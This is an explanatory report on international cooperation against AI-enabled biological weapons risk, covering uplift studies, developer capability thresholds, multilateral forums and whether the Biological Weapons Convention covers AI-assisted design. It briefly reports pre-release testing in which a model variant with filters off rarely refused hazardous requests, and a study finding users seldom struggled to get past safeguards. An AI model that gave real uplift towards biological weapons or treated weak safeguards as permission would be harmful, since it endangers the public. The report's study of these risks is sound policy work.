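# International cooperation on biological risks from AI: the multilateral forums and their obstacles

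## How AI bears on biological risk, and where countries discuss it

International cooperation on biological risks from AI is joint work by governments, scientists and companies in different countries to keep AI systems from helping anyone deliberately cause disease. It draws on arms control and the governance of advanced AI. Arms control includes the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975 that more than 185 countries have joined. The governance of advanced AI is much younger, and governments held their first summit on AI safety in Britain in November 2023. Specialists in disease, weapons and software still tend to work in separate institutions. In *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy*, a German Marshall Fund essay from September 2026, Yukimasa Matsuzawa and two co-authors argue that this fragmentation increasingly hinders practical work, because the people who understand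 the new risks are spread across ministries, laboratories and firms in different countries.

### Biological weapons and dual use

A biological weapon is a living agent, such as a bacterium or a virus, or a toxin (a poison that a living thing makes), intended to sicken or kill people, animals or plants. The term also covers equipment built to spread it. The definition includes intent because the material alone seldom shows whether it is meant as a weapon. A vaccine maker and a weapons programme may keep the same bacterium. The BWC therefore prohibits agents based on their purpose and has no list of banned germs.

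Specialists call knowledge, equipment or software dual-use when it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a research review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), gives an example from chemistry in which scientists used an AI model meant for finding medicines to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. The review distinguishes biosecurity, which concerns deliberate or unauthorised harm, from biosafety, which concerns accidents in legitimate research. This report is about biosecurity.

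Dual use makes suspicious behaviour hard to identify. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had blocked some scientists. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company objected to their using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The phrase describes only a possible use. A company that sees only a user's questions can rarely tell a weapons researcher from someone who studies the same organism to treat the disease it causes.

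Would-be attackers have needed laboratory skill as well as materials. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to make biological weapons, despite having money and trained scientists. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by watching and repeating, and it is hard to convey in written instructions. The main factual dispute in this field is whether AI can substitute for that skill.

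### Two kinds of AI model

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text. They can explain things, write computer code, plan work and troubleshoot. Biological AI models learn from biological data instead, usually the sequences of genes or proteins, and make predictions about molecules or design new ones. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Another, Evo 2, generates new genetic sequences and was trained on about nine trillion units of DNA, according to Chan and colleagues. Researchers have used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria.

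A language model can explain unfamiliar material to a beginner in plain words, while most biological models are useful only to people who already know what to ask and how to test the answer. The safeguards also differ. A language model usually runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can train it to refuse requests, monitor conversations and close accounts. With a biological model there is often no conversation to monitor, and many of these models are free to download. Their developers have tried other measures, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers left out viruses known to infect humans, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further. Chan and colleagues conclude from this that leaving data out is not enough by itself.

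In November 2026 the distinction between general and biological models became less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* summarises a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, in which the company's general models designed new proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of attaching to five chosen targets. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and pick candidates for testing, and predicting a protein's complete structure remained a clear weakness. Even so, a rule written only for "biological models" would not cover a general model that does part of the same job.

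### What the studies of uplift found

AI's contribution is called uplift, which means how much better a person does a task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. For example, a chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook.

The first controlled studies, described by Chan and colleagues, found that language models gave little help. In an OpenAI test with 100 participants, GPT-4 provided at most a mild gain over using the internet alone, too small to distinguish from chance. In an exercise at the research organisation RAND, teams planned biological attacks on paper, and those with a language model produced plans no more viable than those without. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and neither included laboratory work.

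*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help novices do laboratory work in biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a well-equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The five tasks represented the steps a virologist takes to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received safety training and a short course in using language models, then worked without guidance. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had made them.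 The researchers had the models' safety classifiers (filters that catch hazardous exchanges) switched off, so the trial tested what the models could do and not how well safeguards hold.

The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

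The trial had too few successes to rule out an effect from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but saw only nine successes in all. They later calculated that the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Unlike the main result, the secondary measures favoured the AI group. In growing cells, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people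 had finished, so it is less reliable than the main measure. It is still the best available estimate of the size of the effect in laboratory work, and it probably rules out a very large one for these people and these models.

One reason is that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and beginners could not spot the errors. Another is that two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which fits the idea that hand skills are easier to learn from demonstration than from text.

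The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the work into separate exercises, so even a participant who passed them all would not have shown that they could run such a project alone. The paper also warns against using the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models and better tools may do more.

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, seems at first to contradict the trial. It tested beginners on biology that needs only a computer ("in silico"). Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with AI or without. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The researchers report that beginners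 with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it.

The interval printed beside that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which overstates the increase in percentage terms. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, which is closer to a three-and-a-half-fold increase but still a large effect. On a test of practical virology problems, beginners with AI averaged 0.277, compared with 0.051 for beginners without it and 0.222 for experts who had the internet but no AI. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher than the beginners with AI, 0.325 to 0.253. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, perhaps because the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper. On most of the tests where a comparison was possible, the best model working alone outscored the beginners who were using models, so the beginners were not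 getting as much from the systems as they could have.

Zhang and colleagues add that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. They take this as evidence that the safeguards barely worked. A direct test would give stronger evidence, because participants may have met obstacles without mentioning them, and a person planning an attack would ask different questions from those in a benchmark.

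The participants in both studies used much the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the contrast between the results. The difference in tasks probably explains most of it. AI helped a good deal with reading, reasoning and code, and much less with pipetting and handling living cells. Chan and colleagues draw a similar distinction and warn against comparing the numbers directly. They also cite an analysis that suggests researchers have overstated the barrier of tacit knowledge. This is a fair challenge, since one underpowered trial cannot settle how high the barrier is. People who have taken a university course in biology may also gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and notice bad answers.

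### How developers judge their own models

Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old. For current models, the main public evidence is system cards, the reports developers publish when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) places both versions of the model at the company's High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, High meant that a model could give novices meaningful help towards known threats. A higher rating, Critical, was for models that could, for example, help experts create new threats.

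Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose talent is the limiting factor in developing a novel weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it again judged that the models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

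Part of the evidence for the November decision came from an exercise with teams of experts, which Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* with extracts from the card. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in its 16 hours without the model. In another about rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that the work would take someone without the model 15 working days. But no submission in this or earlier rounds had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as mistaking small variations on existing work for new ideas. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have reversed it.

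That objection applies widely. The developer writes the threshold, designs most of the tests, and then decides whether to sell the product. Outside checks exist, but on a small scale. SecureBio, a non-profit research group, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra, the larger of the two versions, from 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with "mixed changes" against its predecessors and no distinct improvement in biology. SecureBio also found that an early variant, tested with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests in one hazardous category. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

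Some developers rate their models as useful to a beginner seeking a known weapon, although beginners in the best laboratory trial gained little from AI. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the rated models were released about a year after the trial ended, and a company that sets its safeguards by the rating has reason to err on the high side. No one has yet run a laboratory trial with current models. Until someone does, the ratings are informed judgements by interested parties, and governments that use them depend on a few companies in one country.

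### Why the risk crosses borders

AI models cross borders easily. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, subscribers to four of its ChatGPT plans could use it from the first day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A decision in San Francisco about what the model refuses therefore also takes effect in Buenos Aires, with no Argentine official involved. Biological models are even more dispersed. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The survey examined 57 of the most advanced closely, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, which means no government can recall them once people have downloaded them.

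Orders for DNA also cross borders. Commercial firms make genetic material to order, turning digital designs into physical molecules. A country can require only the firms on its own territory to screen orders and customers. According to a November 2026 report in Hindustan Times, the US Congress had not passed a law requiring this, though the heads of several leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking for one.

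The COVID-19 pandemic reached nearly every country within months, so even a country with no AI industry and no companies that make synthetic DNA is exposed to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, quotes a participant in its meetings on this point in *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*. The participant said that a country must invest for years before it can benefit from AI, but "the risks will come for free".

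How many countries need to cooperate depends on which part of the problem they are addressing. A handful of companies, most of them in two countries, build the most capable general models. If the main danger comes from those models, national rules and a few bilateral deals might be enough to manage most of the risk. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is an example of how much one government can do. According to Hindustan Times, it has £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. The argument for relying on national rules and bilateral deals is weaker for DNA synthesis and for biological models, whose makers are in dozens of countries. It also assumes that the same countries will keep their lead in general models, which NTI expects they will not.

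### What counts as a multilateral forum

In this report, a multilateral forum is a standing or repeated meeting of three or more countries, or of experts from them, that is not limited to intelligence allies. This excludes close intelligence partnerships such as the Five Eyes, in which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share secret intelligence under arrangements that date back to the 1940s.

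The first difference is membership. The Five Eyes has admitted no new full member since the 1950s, while any state may join the BWC, including one that the others suspect of breaking it.

That affects what participants can say. Partners with common rules for handling secrets can share a suspect's name or an intercepted message, and by custom the country that supplied the information decides who else may receive it. In a forum of 150 delegations, a speaker has to assume that every government will learn what is said. Forums therefore discuss methods, standards and published science. Even these can be sensitive, because a detailed account of how a safeguard works may help someone defeat it. True information that could help someone cause harm is called an information hazard.

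An intelligence partner that dislikes a joint project can usually stay out and let the others proceed. Many multilateral bodies, however, decide by consensus, adopting a text only if no participating state objects, so a single government can block it. But the texts they do adopt have more legitimacy. A screening standard accepted by India, Brazil and China as well as five allies has a much better chance of reaching the firms and laboratories that need to apply it than one from the allies alone.

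Talks between two countries can be as confidential as their governments like, and only those two governments have to agree, but their agreements don't commit any other country.

Some arrangements do not fit neatly into one of these types. The network of national AI institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, was founded by nine countries and the European Union in November 2024. It counts as a multilateral forum, even though four of the nine countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Kenya, Singapore, Japan and South Korea were also founders, and the members work together on testing methods, which does not require secret intelligence. But when the British and American institutes test a model together before its release, they are using a two-country channel, even though both belong to the network.

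The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) set up the AIxBio Global Forum, which it describes as a platform for AI developers, biosecurity experts, life scientists and government policymakers, with attention to both richer and poorer regions. The forum fits this report's definition of a multilateral forum, which also covers meetings of experts from three or more countries. However, it is not a meeting of states, and no participant can commit a government.

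Talks on AI between the United States and China, whose officials first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, are bilateral rather than multilateral. They are still relevant because most of the leading AI developers are in these two countries, and what the two agree on can determine whether a wider agreement is worth having.

### The forums by type

The forums in the table fall into four types. Among them, the International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's rules for how countries report and respond to outbreaks that may spread abroad. The Australia Group is an informal arrangement, begun in 1985, through which exporting countries align their controls on goods that could be used for chemical or biological weapons.

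| Type | Forum | Members | How it decides | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Biological Weapons Convention | More than 185 countries | Consensus, in practice | The treaty binds its members; measures they have added since, such as yearly reports, are political commitments |
| Treaty body | International Health Regulations | Nearly all countries | The World Health Assembly can amend by vote; a country may opt out of a change | Binding on countries that have not opted out, without penalties |
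| UN process | UN General Assembly | 193 countries | Majority or two-thirds vote, though many texts pass without one | Recommendations only |
| Group of governments | Australia Group | Some forty countries and the European Union | Consensus | None; members apply the shared lists through their own export laws |
| Group of governments | Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its founding in 2024 | Agreement among members | None |
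| Expert forum | AIxBio Global Forum | Experts from industry, science and government | No vote of states; working groups develop proposals | None |

Only the treaty bodies can make binding rules, and neither treaty was written with AI in mind. The BWC is closer in subject, but its members can add to it only if none of them objects. They review it about every five years, and the tenth review is due in 2027. The General Assembly can outvote an objector, but the objector may ignore the resulting text. The smaller groups move faster because they leave out the governments most likely to disagree, including some whose conduct worries the members.

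NTI faced the same trade-off when choosing a structure for its own forum. It compared seven existing organisations, of which the most authoritative was the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency through which 193 countries set standards for air travel. Each standard takes about two years, which NTI thought was probably too slow for AI. An independent body could move quickly but might have little reach without official ties. NTI considered joining a UN agency in the longer run, and thought countries were unlikely to agree on a new one for AI "in the current geopolitical environment". For the near term, it recommended an independent forum supported by a growing group of willing states.

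## Whether the ban on biological weapons covers AI

If governments are unlikely to create a new agency for AI, they will have to rely on existing rules. The most important is the BWC, which opened for signature in 1972 and does not mention computers or software. If its ban covers work done with AI, most of the world's governments already have duties in this area and need only carry them out; otherwise, they would have to agree on new ones.

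### What the treaty requires

The ban is in Article I, where each state party promises never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins if their type or quantity has no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease, for example by making a vaccine.) The ban applies wherever the germs or toxins came from and however they were produced. It also covers weapons, equipment and delivery devices designed to use such germs or toxins in war or for any other hostile purpose.

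Specialists call this test of type and quantity the general purpose criterion. It allows a hospital laboratory to keep a small sample of a dangerous bacterium to check its diagnostic tests. A government that grows the same bacterium by the tonne, with no vaccine or treatment work to justify that amount, breaks the treaty. The clause on delivery devices has no exception for peaceful purposes, so a state that builds a germ bomb to test its own defences would find it much harder to argue that it has complied.

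Article III's rule on transfers is broader than its rule on assistance. A state party may not transfer any of the banned items "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes a company or a terrorist group. The rule against assisting, encouraging or inducing others to make or acquire these items names only "any State, group of States or international organizations". A summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Biological Weapons Convention*, uses "anyone" instead, which is wider than the treaty's wording. In 2011 the states parties agreed that Article III covers recipients down to the "sub-national" level, according to the *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference of the States Parties*. But the word "recipient" belongs to the rule on transfers, and a person can assist someone by explaining how to do something, without transferring any of the banned items.

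Article IV requires each state party to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of the banned items on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The duty to prevent goes further than the duty to prohibit, so a country that passes a criminal law but never enforces it has met only part of its obligation.

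Articles V, VI and VII concern suspected breaches. Under Article V, states consult one another. Under Article VI, a state may complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. No state had used Article VI by 2011. In 2022 Russia took allegations of American-backed weapons work in Ukraine to the Council, and other countries' representatives rejected them, as Bijl, Cürük and Ding recount in *The INTENT Framework* (2025). Article VII obliges states parties to help a member if the Council decides that a violation has endangered that member. The treaty has no inspectors to establish the facts.

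Article X requires states parties to help one another exchange equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology. They have long disagreed about whether export controls are compatible with that duty.

### The countries outside the treaty, and resolution 1540

In June 2026 UNODA listed 189 states parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and four signatories that had not ratified it. In March 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres had counted 188 parties and nine states outside the treaty, in *On 50-Year Mark, Secretary-General Urges 9 States to Join Biological Weapons Convention*. The main absentees are Egypt and Syria, which have signed but not ratified, and Israel, which has not signed. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg still listed all three as outside the treaty in November 2026. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are parties, so any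 gap in the treaty's coverage of AI comes mainly from its wording rather than from missing members.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* to address the danger that terrorists and traffickers might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution legally binds every UN member, including those outside the Biological Weapons Convention, as Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) explains. The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body acting without the lawful authority of any state. States must not give any support to non-state actors who seek such weapons, and must pass and enforce laws that forbid them to make, acquire or use the weapons. These laws must also cover attempts and accomplices. States report on their progress to a committee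 of the Council.

Resolution 1540 also requires controls on "related materials". These include technology that could help someone design a weapon, but only if a treaty, an export-control arrangement or a national list already covers it. An AI model could therefore come under the resolution if governments put it on a list.

### The argument that the ban already applies

The case for reading the BWC to cover AI-assisted work runs as follows:

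1. Article I forbids a state party to develop a biological agent that has no peaceful justification, whatever the agent's origin.
2. Article I applies to new science, including AI.
3. Designing an agent is part of developing it.
4. A state that uses AI to design an agent with no peaceful justification therefore breaks Article I, even if it has made nothing yet.

The treaty's text settles the point about origin. The claim about new science rests on understandings that the states parties have adopted at their Review Conferences. In 1986 they agreed that Article I applies to developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and biotechnology (University of Bradford, *Lecture No 8*, 2024). By 1996 the list also included molecular biology and applications of genome studies (Fourth Review Conference, *Final Document*). General wording later replaced the list. In 2011 the states confirmed that the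 ban covers every advance in the life sciences, whether in knowledge or in technique, as well as advances in "other fields of science relevant to the Convention". They repeated this in 2016 (UNODA, *Science and technology*).

The treaty's member states have agreed nothing newer. At the Ninth Review Conference, in December 2022, the president dropped the usual article-by-article review because delegations could not agree on its contents, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT during the conference. The argument that the ban covers AI therefore depends on general wording that predates modern language models, though it is hard to deny that AI is now a relevant field. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) records that experts from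 32 countries, at an exercise in Trieste in 2024, regarded language models and biological design tools as highly relevant to the treaty. Those experts had no authority to interpret the treaty for governments.

The understandings are not amendments, but they carry legal weight. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for interpreting treaties, requires interpreters to take account of later agreements between the parties about what their treaty means. States have filled a larger gap in the BWC this way. Article I bans making or acquiring biological weapons, which a state would have to do before using them. It does not list use among the forbidden acts, but the 2011 conference reaffirmed that the article effectively prohibits it.

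The Vienna Convention also starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, and designing something is ordinarily part of developing it. A company that has spent five years on drawings for a new aircraft has been developing it, even if the aircraft has never flown. Article I lists developing and producing separately, which would add little if development began only when production did.

Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, use similar reasoning to show that the treaty covers DNA made to order by machine. They add two principles of international law. The first is that interpreters should read broad terms in light of later technical change, and the treaty's phrase "biological agents ... whatever their origin" is extremely broad. The second is that international law applies to new technology unless states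 have excluded it. The International Court of Justice took this view in 1996, when it advised that the law of armed conflict governs all weapons, whatever technology they use.

### The objection that a file is not a weapon

Article I names agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, and a sceptical lawyer would reply to the argument above that an AI model and a sequence file are none of these. Synthetic DNA is a physical substance, but a model is a very large set of numbers (its weights) that a computer uses to turn an input into an output, and a sequence file is text that records the order of the units in a stretch of DNA.

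The existing understandings do not establish that the ban covers AI. States have agreed that it covers the "components" of agents, but a component of a virus is a physical part, such as a gene or a protein, and a file only describes that part. The treaty's term "equipment" does not fit either, since it refers to equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes, and a protein-design program, like a centrifuge, is not designed for that. The negotiators listed scientific and technological information alongside equipment and materials in Article X but left it out of Article I, which suggests that they did not intend the ban to cover it. The principle that existing law applies to new technology is of limited help, because it keeps a rule in force when the tools change but does not extend the rule to new kinds of things.

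The objection also has some support from biology. The Trieste experts noted that AI tools produce digital outputs, and turning these into biological material takes laboratories, production equipment and skilled people. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* quotes a similar finding by the US National Academies, that AI tools do not necessarily lower the barriers between a digital design and a physical organism.

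States have also disagreed about much simpler cases. Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft in 1996. At the BWC meetings that followed, according to Bijl and colleagues, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the treaty did not cover insects. Given that disagreement, governments are unlikely to agree quickly on whether the treaty covers the numbers that make up an AI model.

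The objection is right that model weights and sequence files are not biological weapons, and that a state does not break the treaty merely by holding them. It is much weaker when applied to what a state does with them, because Article I forbids developing a biological weapon as well as having one, and development happens before the weapon exists. The better reading is that the ban covers a state's use of a model to work towards a prohibited agent, but not the model itself.

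This distinction helps explain why two papers that NTI published in 2025 reached opposite conclusions. Bijl and colleagues hold that the 1972 definition still works, because a pathogen is a biological agent even if AI designed it or a chatbot helped someone make it. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025), in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, argue that technology is outpacing the definition and leaving an "accountability vacuum", and they want to expand it. The definition covers the finished weapon but leaves out most of the people who supply tools along the way, a gap that a country could address without rewriting Article I.

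Amending the treaty would in any case be slow. An amendment takes effect once a majority of the states parties, currently 95 of 189, accept it. NTI notes that it then binds only the states that have accepted it, so members might be bound by different definitions for years.

### Four cases

A state whose scientists design a harmful agent on a computer for a hostile purpose has begun to develop a biological weapon and has broken Article I, even if they make nothing. The state would probably answer that it had only done research, which Article I does not mention. That defence becomes less convincing as the work moves from understanding how organisms behave to choosing a design to build.

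Proving a violation would be harder than finding a legal argument for one. Under the general purpose criterion, an investigator can examine type and quantity, but a design on a disk has no quantity. A stock of bacteria far larger than any vaccine plant needs is evidence of a weapons programme, whereas a file may look the same whether its owner wants a weapon or a vaccine. Other states would have to rely on orders, budgets, witnesses or intelligence to show what the file was for.

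Suppose a company's chatbot helps a terrorist work towards a biological weapon. The company has not broken the BWC, because only states are parties to it. Its home government has not broken it either, because it has transferred nothing and the rule against assistance covers only help to states and international organisations. Resolution 1540 forbids governments to support terrorists, but merely hosting the company is not support. The resolution also requires states to have laws that cover accomplices, but criminal law usually treats someone as an accomplice only if they knew what they were helping with, and a company rarely knows this about one user among millions.

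That leaves the duty to prevent in Article IV. If the terrorist works in the company's home country, that country's government clearly has this duty. If he works abroad, the duty falls most clearly on the country where he is, which may have no power over the company. The home government could still be at fault, because the treaty does not define "necessary measures" and what is necessary depends on the danger. Some developers now judge that their own models can give beginners meaningful help towards known weapons. A government that let them sell such models without safeguards would struggle to show that it had done what was necessary. It could cite the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the main measure than those without it. No international body has ruled on the question.

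A published biological model with open weights falls under even fewer rules. If a university posts one online for vaccine research, neither the university nor its government breaks the treaty, because the purpose is peaceful, the weights are not a biological agent, and Article X favours the exchange of scientific information. If someone in another country later uses the model to design a weapon, that person commits a crime there only if the country has passed a law against it.

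Export controls may not help either. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) reports that transfers of controlled software and technology have grown with the biotechnology industry. But control lists commonly exempt software and technology in the public domain, so a developer could need a licence to send a model to one foreign colleague but not to post it publicly. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* describes open-source models as largely free of any enforceable commitment against harmful use, which is accurate as far as international rules go.

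The last case is a defensive programme that uses a model to design dangerous agents in order to learn what an attacker could do. Article I allows protective purposes, so the work is lawful if protection is the real aim and the programme designs no more than that aim requires. Yet its files could be identical to those of the hostile state in the first case. A government that runs such tests in secret gives its rivals good reason to suspect that it is developing weapons, and perhaps to start a programme of their own.

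Bijl and colleagues propose a way to judge such programmes without proving intent. They would grade each facility on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency, then average the grades to place it in one of four tiers. Placement in the highest tier could be grounds for an investigation. For work on a computer, the grades for oversight and transparency would matter most because there are no samples to count. However, averaging the grades could let careful paperwork hide a serious finding. A facility with the worst possible grade for technical risk and the best for everything else would average 1.75, close to the tier for low-risk work.

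### Duties that fall on states, and on nobody

The following table sets out who has each duty under rules that apply worldwide.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Not to develop, make or keep biological weapons | States parties to the BWC |
| Not to support non-state actors who seek them | All UN members, under resolution 1540 |
| To outlaw private work on such weapons | States parties under Article IV, and all UN members under resolution 1540 |
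| To test an AI model for dangerous biological abilities before release | Nobody |
| To watch for misuse of a model and report it | Nobody |
| To withhold the weights of a hazardous model | Nobody |
| To trace copies of a model after publication | Nobody |

Regional and national laws fill some of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A specialised biological model may fall outside that category, however capable it is. Many companies also test their models and monitor users voluntarily, but they can stop. No worldwide rule forbids a developer that has made no such commitment from releasing an untested model.

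### What a country would have to put into its law

In 2011, the states parties called on one another to pass penal legislation against everything that Article I prohibits. They wanted these laws to apply throughout each state's territory and jurisdiction and, where its constitution allows, to its citizens and companies acting abroad. They also called for measures to keep dangerous agents secure in laboratories and in transit.

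A law that makes it a crime only to possess a biological agent would not cover someone who has designed one but not made it. To cover AI-assisted work, the law would also have to prohibit designing an agent for a hostile purpose and knowingly helping someone else to do so, whether with materials, software or instructions. If the law did not require that the help be given knowingly, it could make criminals of teachers, publishers and the developers of ordinary software.

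Criminal law mostly applies after an offence has been committed, but Article IV also requires prevention. A government could require the companies that build the most capable models to test them before release, add safeguards that match the results, and report to the authorities when a user appears to be working on a weapon. It is debatable how much of this the treaty requires. Smith and colleagues note that national measures range from legislation and regulations to codes of conduct, and each country chooses its own mix. Alexanian and colleagues argue that states are already obliged to control synthetic DNA, and should do so by requiring suppliers to screen orders and customers. If they are right, a country could intervene when a design is made into a physical molecule, even if it never regulated the model that produced the design.

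Any decision to restrict open weights has to come before publication. A workable law would probably cover only the few biological models that tests have shown to have hazardous abilities, because a general licensing rule would burden the peaceful exchange that Article X protects. Legislators would also have to decide whether the public-domain exemption in their export controls should still apply to those models. Defensive testing would need its own permission, with written reasons and an outside reviewer, so that the government could later show other states what the resulting designs were for.

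## How countries could identify emerging threats together

A government has to know which models are hazardous before it can regulate them. Many governments have too few specialists to work that out alone, and those with enough may not trust one another's answers. Joint threat assessment is meant to help with both problems by having experts from several countries look at the same evidence and record what a new development lets people do, how much skill it takes, and how soon that is likely to change.

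A joint assessment relies on published papers, test results and the experts' own experience rather than on secrets exchanged between intelligence partners, so anyone who doubts a conclusion can check the sources. The experts also serve in a personal capacity, so a Brazilian virologist may contradict Brazil's ambassador.

Joint assessment also leaves political judgements to governments. Experts can establish that a model writes genomes for working viruses, but governments decide whether another state wants the model for a weapon and whether anyone should restrict it. In practice these roles overlap, because choosing what to study is partly political and experts who are allowed to make recommendations will sometimes stray into policy. Relying on open evidence also limits an international panel, because the companies that build AI hold much of the best evidence about it, and the panel would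 know only what they publish or hand over.

### The bodies proposed for the BWC

The BWC has no standing scientific body. Its Article XII requires states parties to take account of new science when they review the treaty, and in 2022 they asked their Working Group to design a mechanism to advise them on it. The *Draft final report of the Working Group*, which the group's chair submitted in October 2025, sets out the mechanism's rules in detail, though delegations have since revised parts of the text. The mechanism would be purely advisory and have three parts.

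The Review Group is the largest. Each state party may nominate one expert with a relevant scientific or technical background, so the group could have as many as 189 members. It would meet in Geneva for four days a year and write a broad review of the topics it is given. It is meant to give every country a voice, including those whose scientists rarely sit on international panels.

The Reporting Committee would do the more detailed work. The October 2025 draft gives it 25 members from universities, research institutes, the biological industry, and defence and military organisations. They would meet twice a year for three days each time and produce findings and recommendations. In August 2026 delegations agreed that the committee could also hold informal online meetings as often as necessary. These meetings would be useful because the two standing bodies would otherwise have ten days a year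 between them to follow all of the life sciences.

Temporary working groups would each study a single question that needs outside specialists. Under the October 2025 draft, a group could have up to 15 members, who need not belong to either standing body. These groups are the most likely way for AI engineers to take part, since a health or defence ministry might never think to nominate them. But the draft requires every member to be a citizen of a BWC state party, which would exclude an Israeli specialist, for example.

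Under that draft, the Reporting Committee recommends a temporary group, and the mechanism's chairperson proposes it to the states parties. The group is formed if no state objects before a deadline (diplomats call this a silence procedure) and there is enough funding. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in February 2026 delegations added a rule requiring 60 days' notice before a new group meets, unless its members agree to start sooner. Delegations had considered a special category of "emergency meeting" but feared a long argument about what counts as an emergency.

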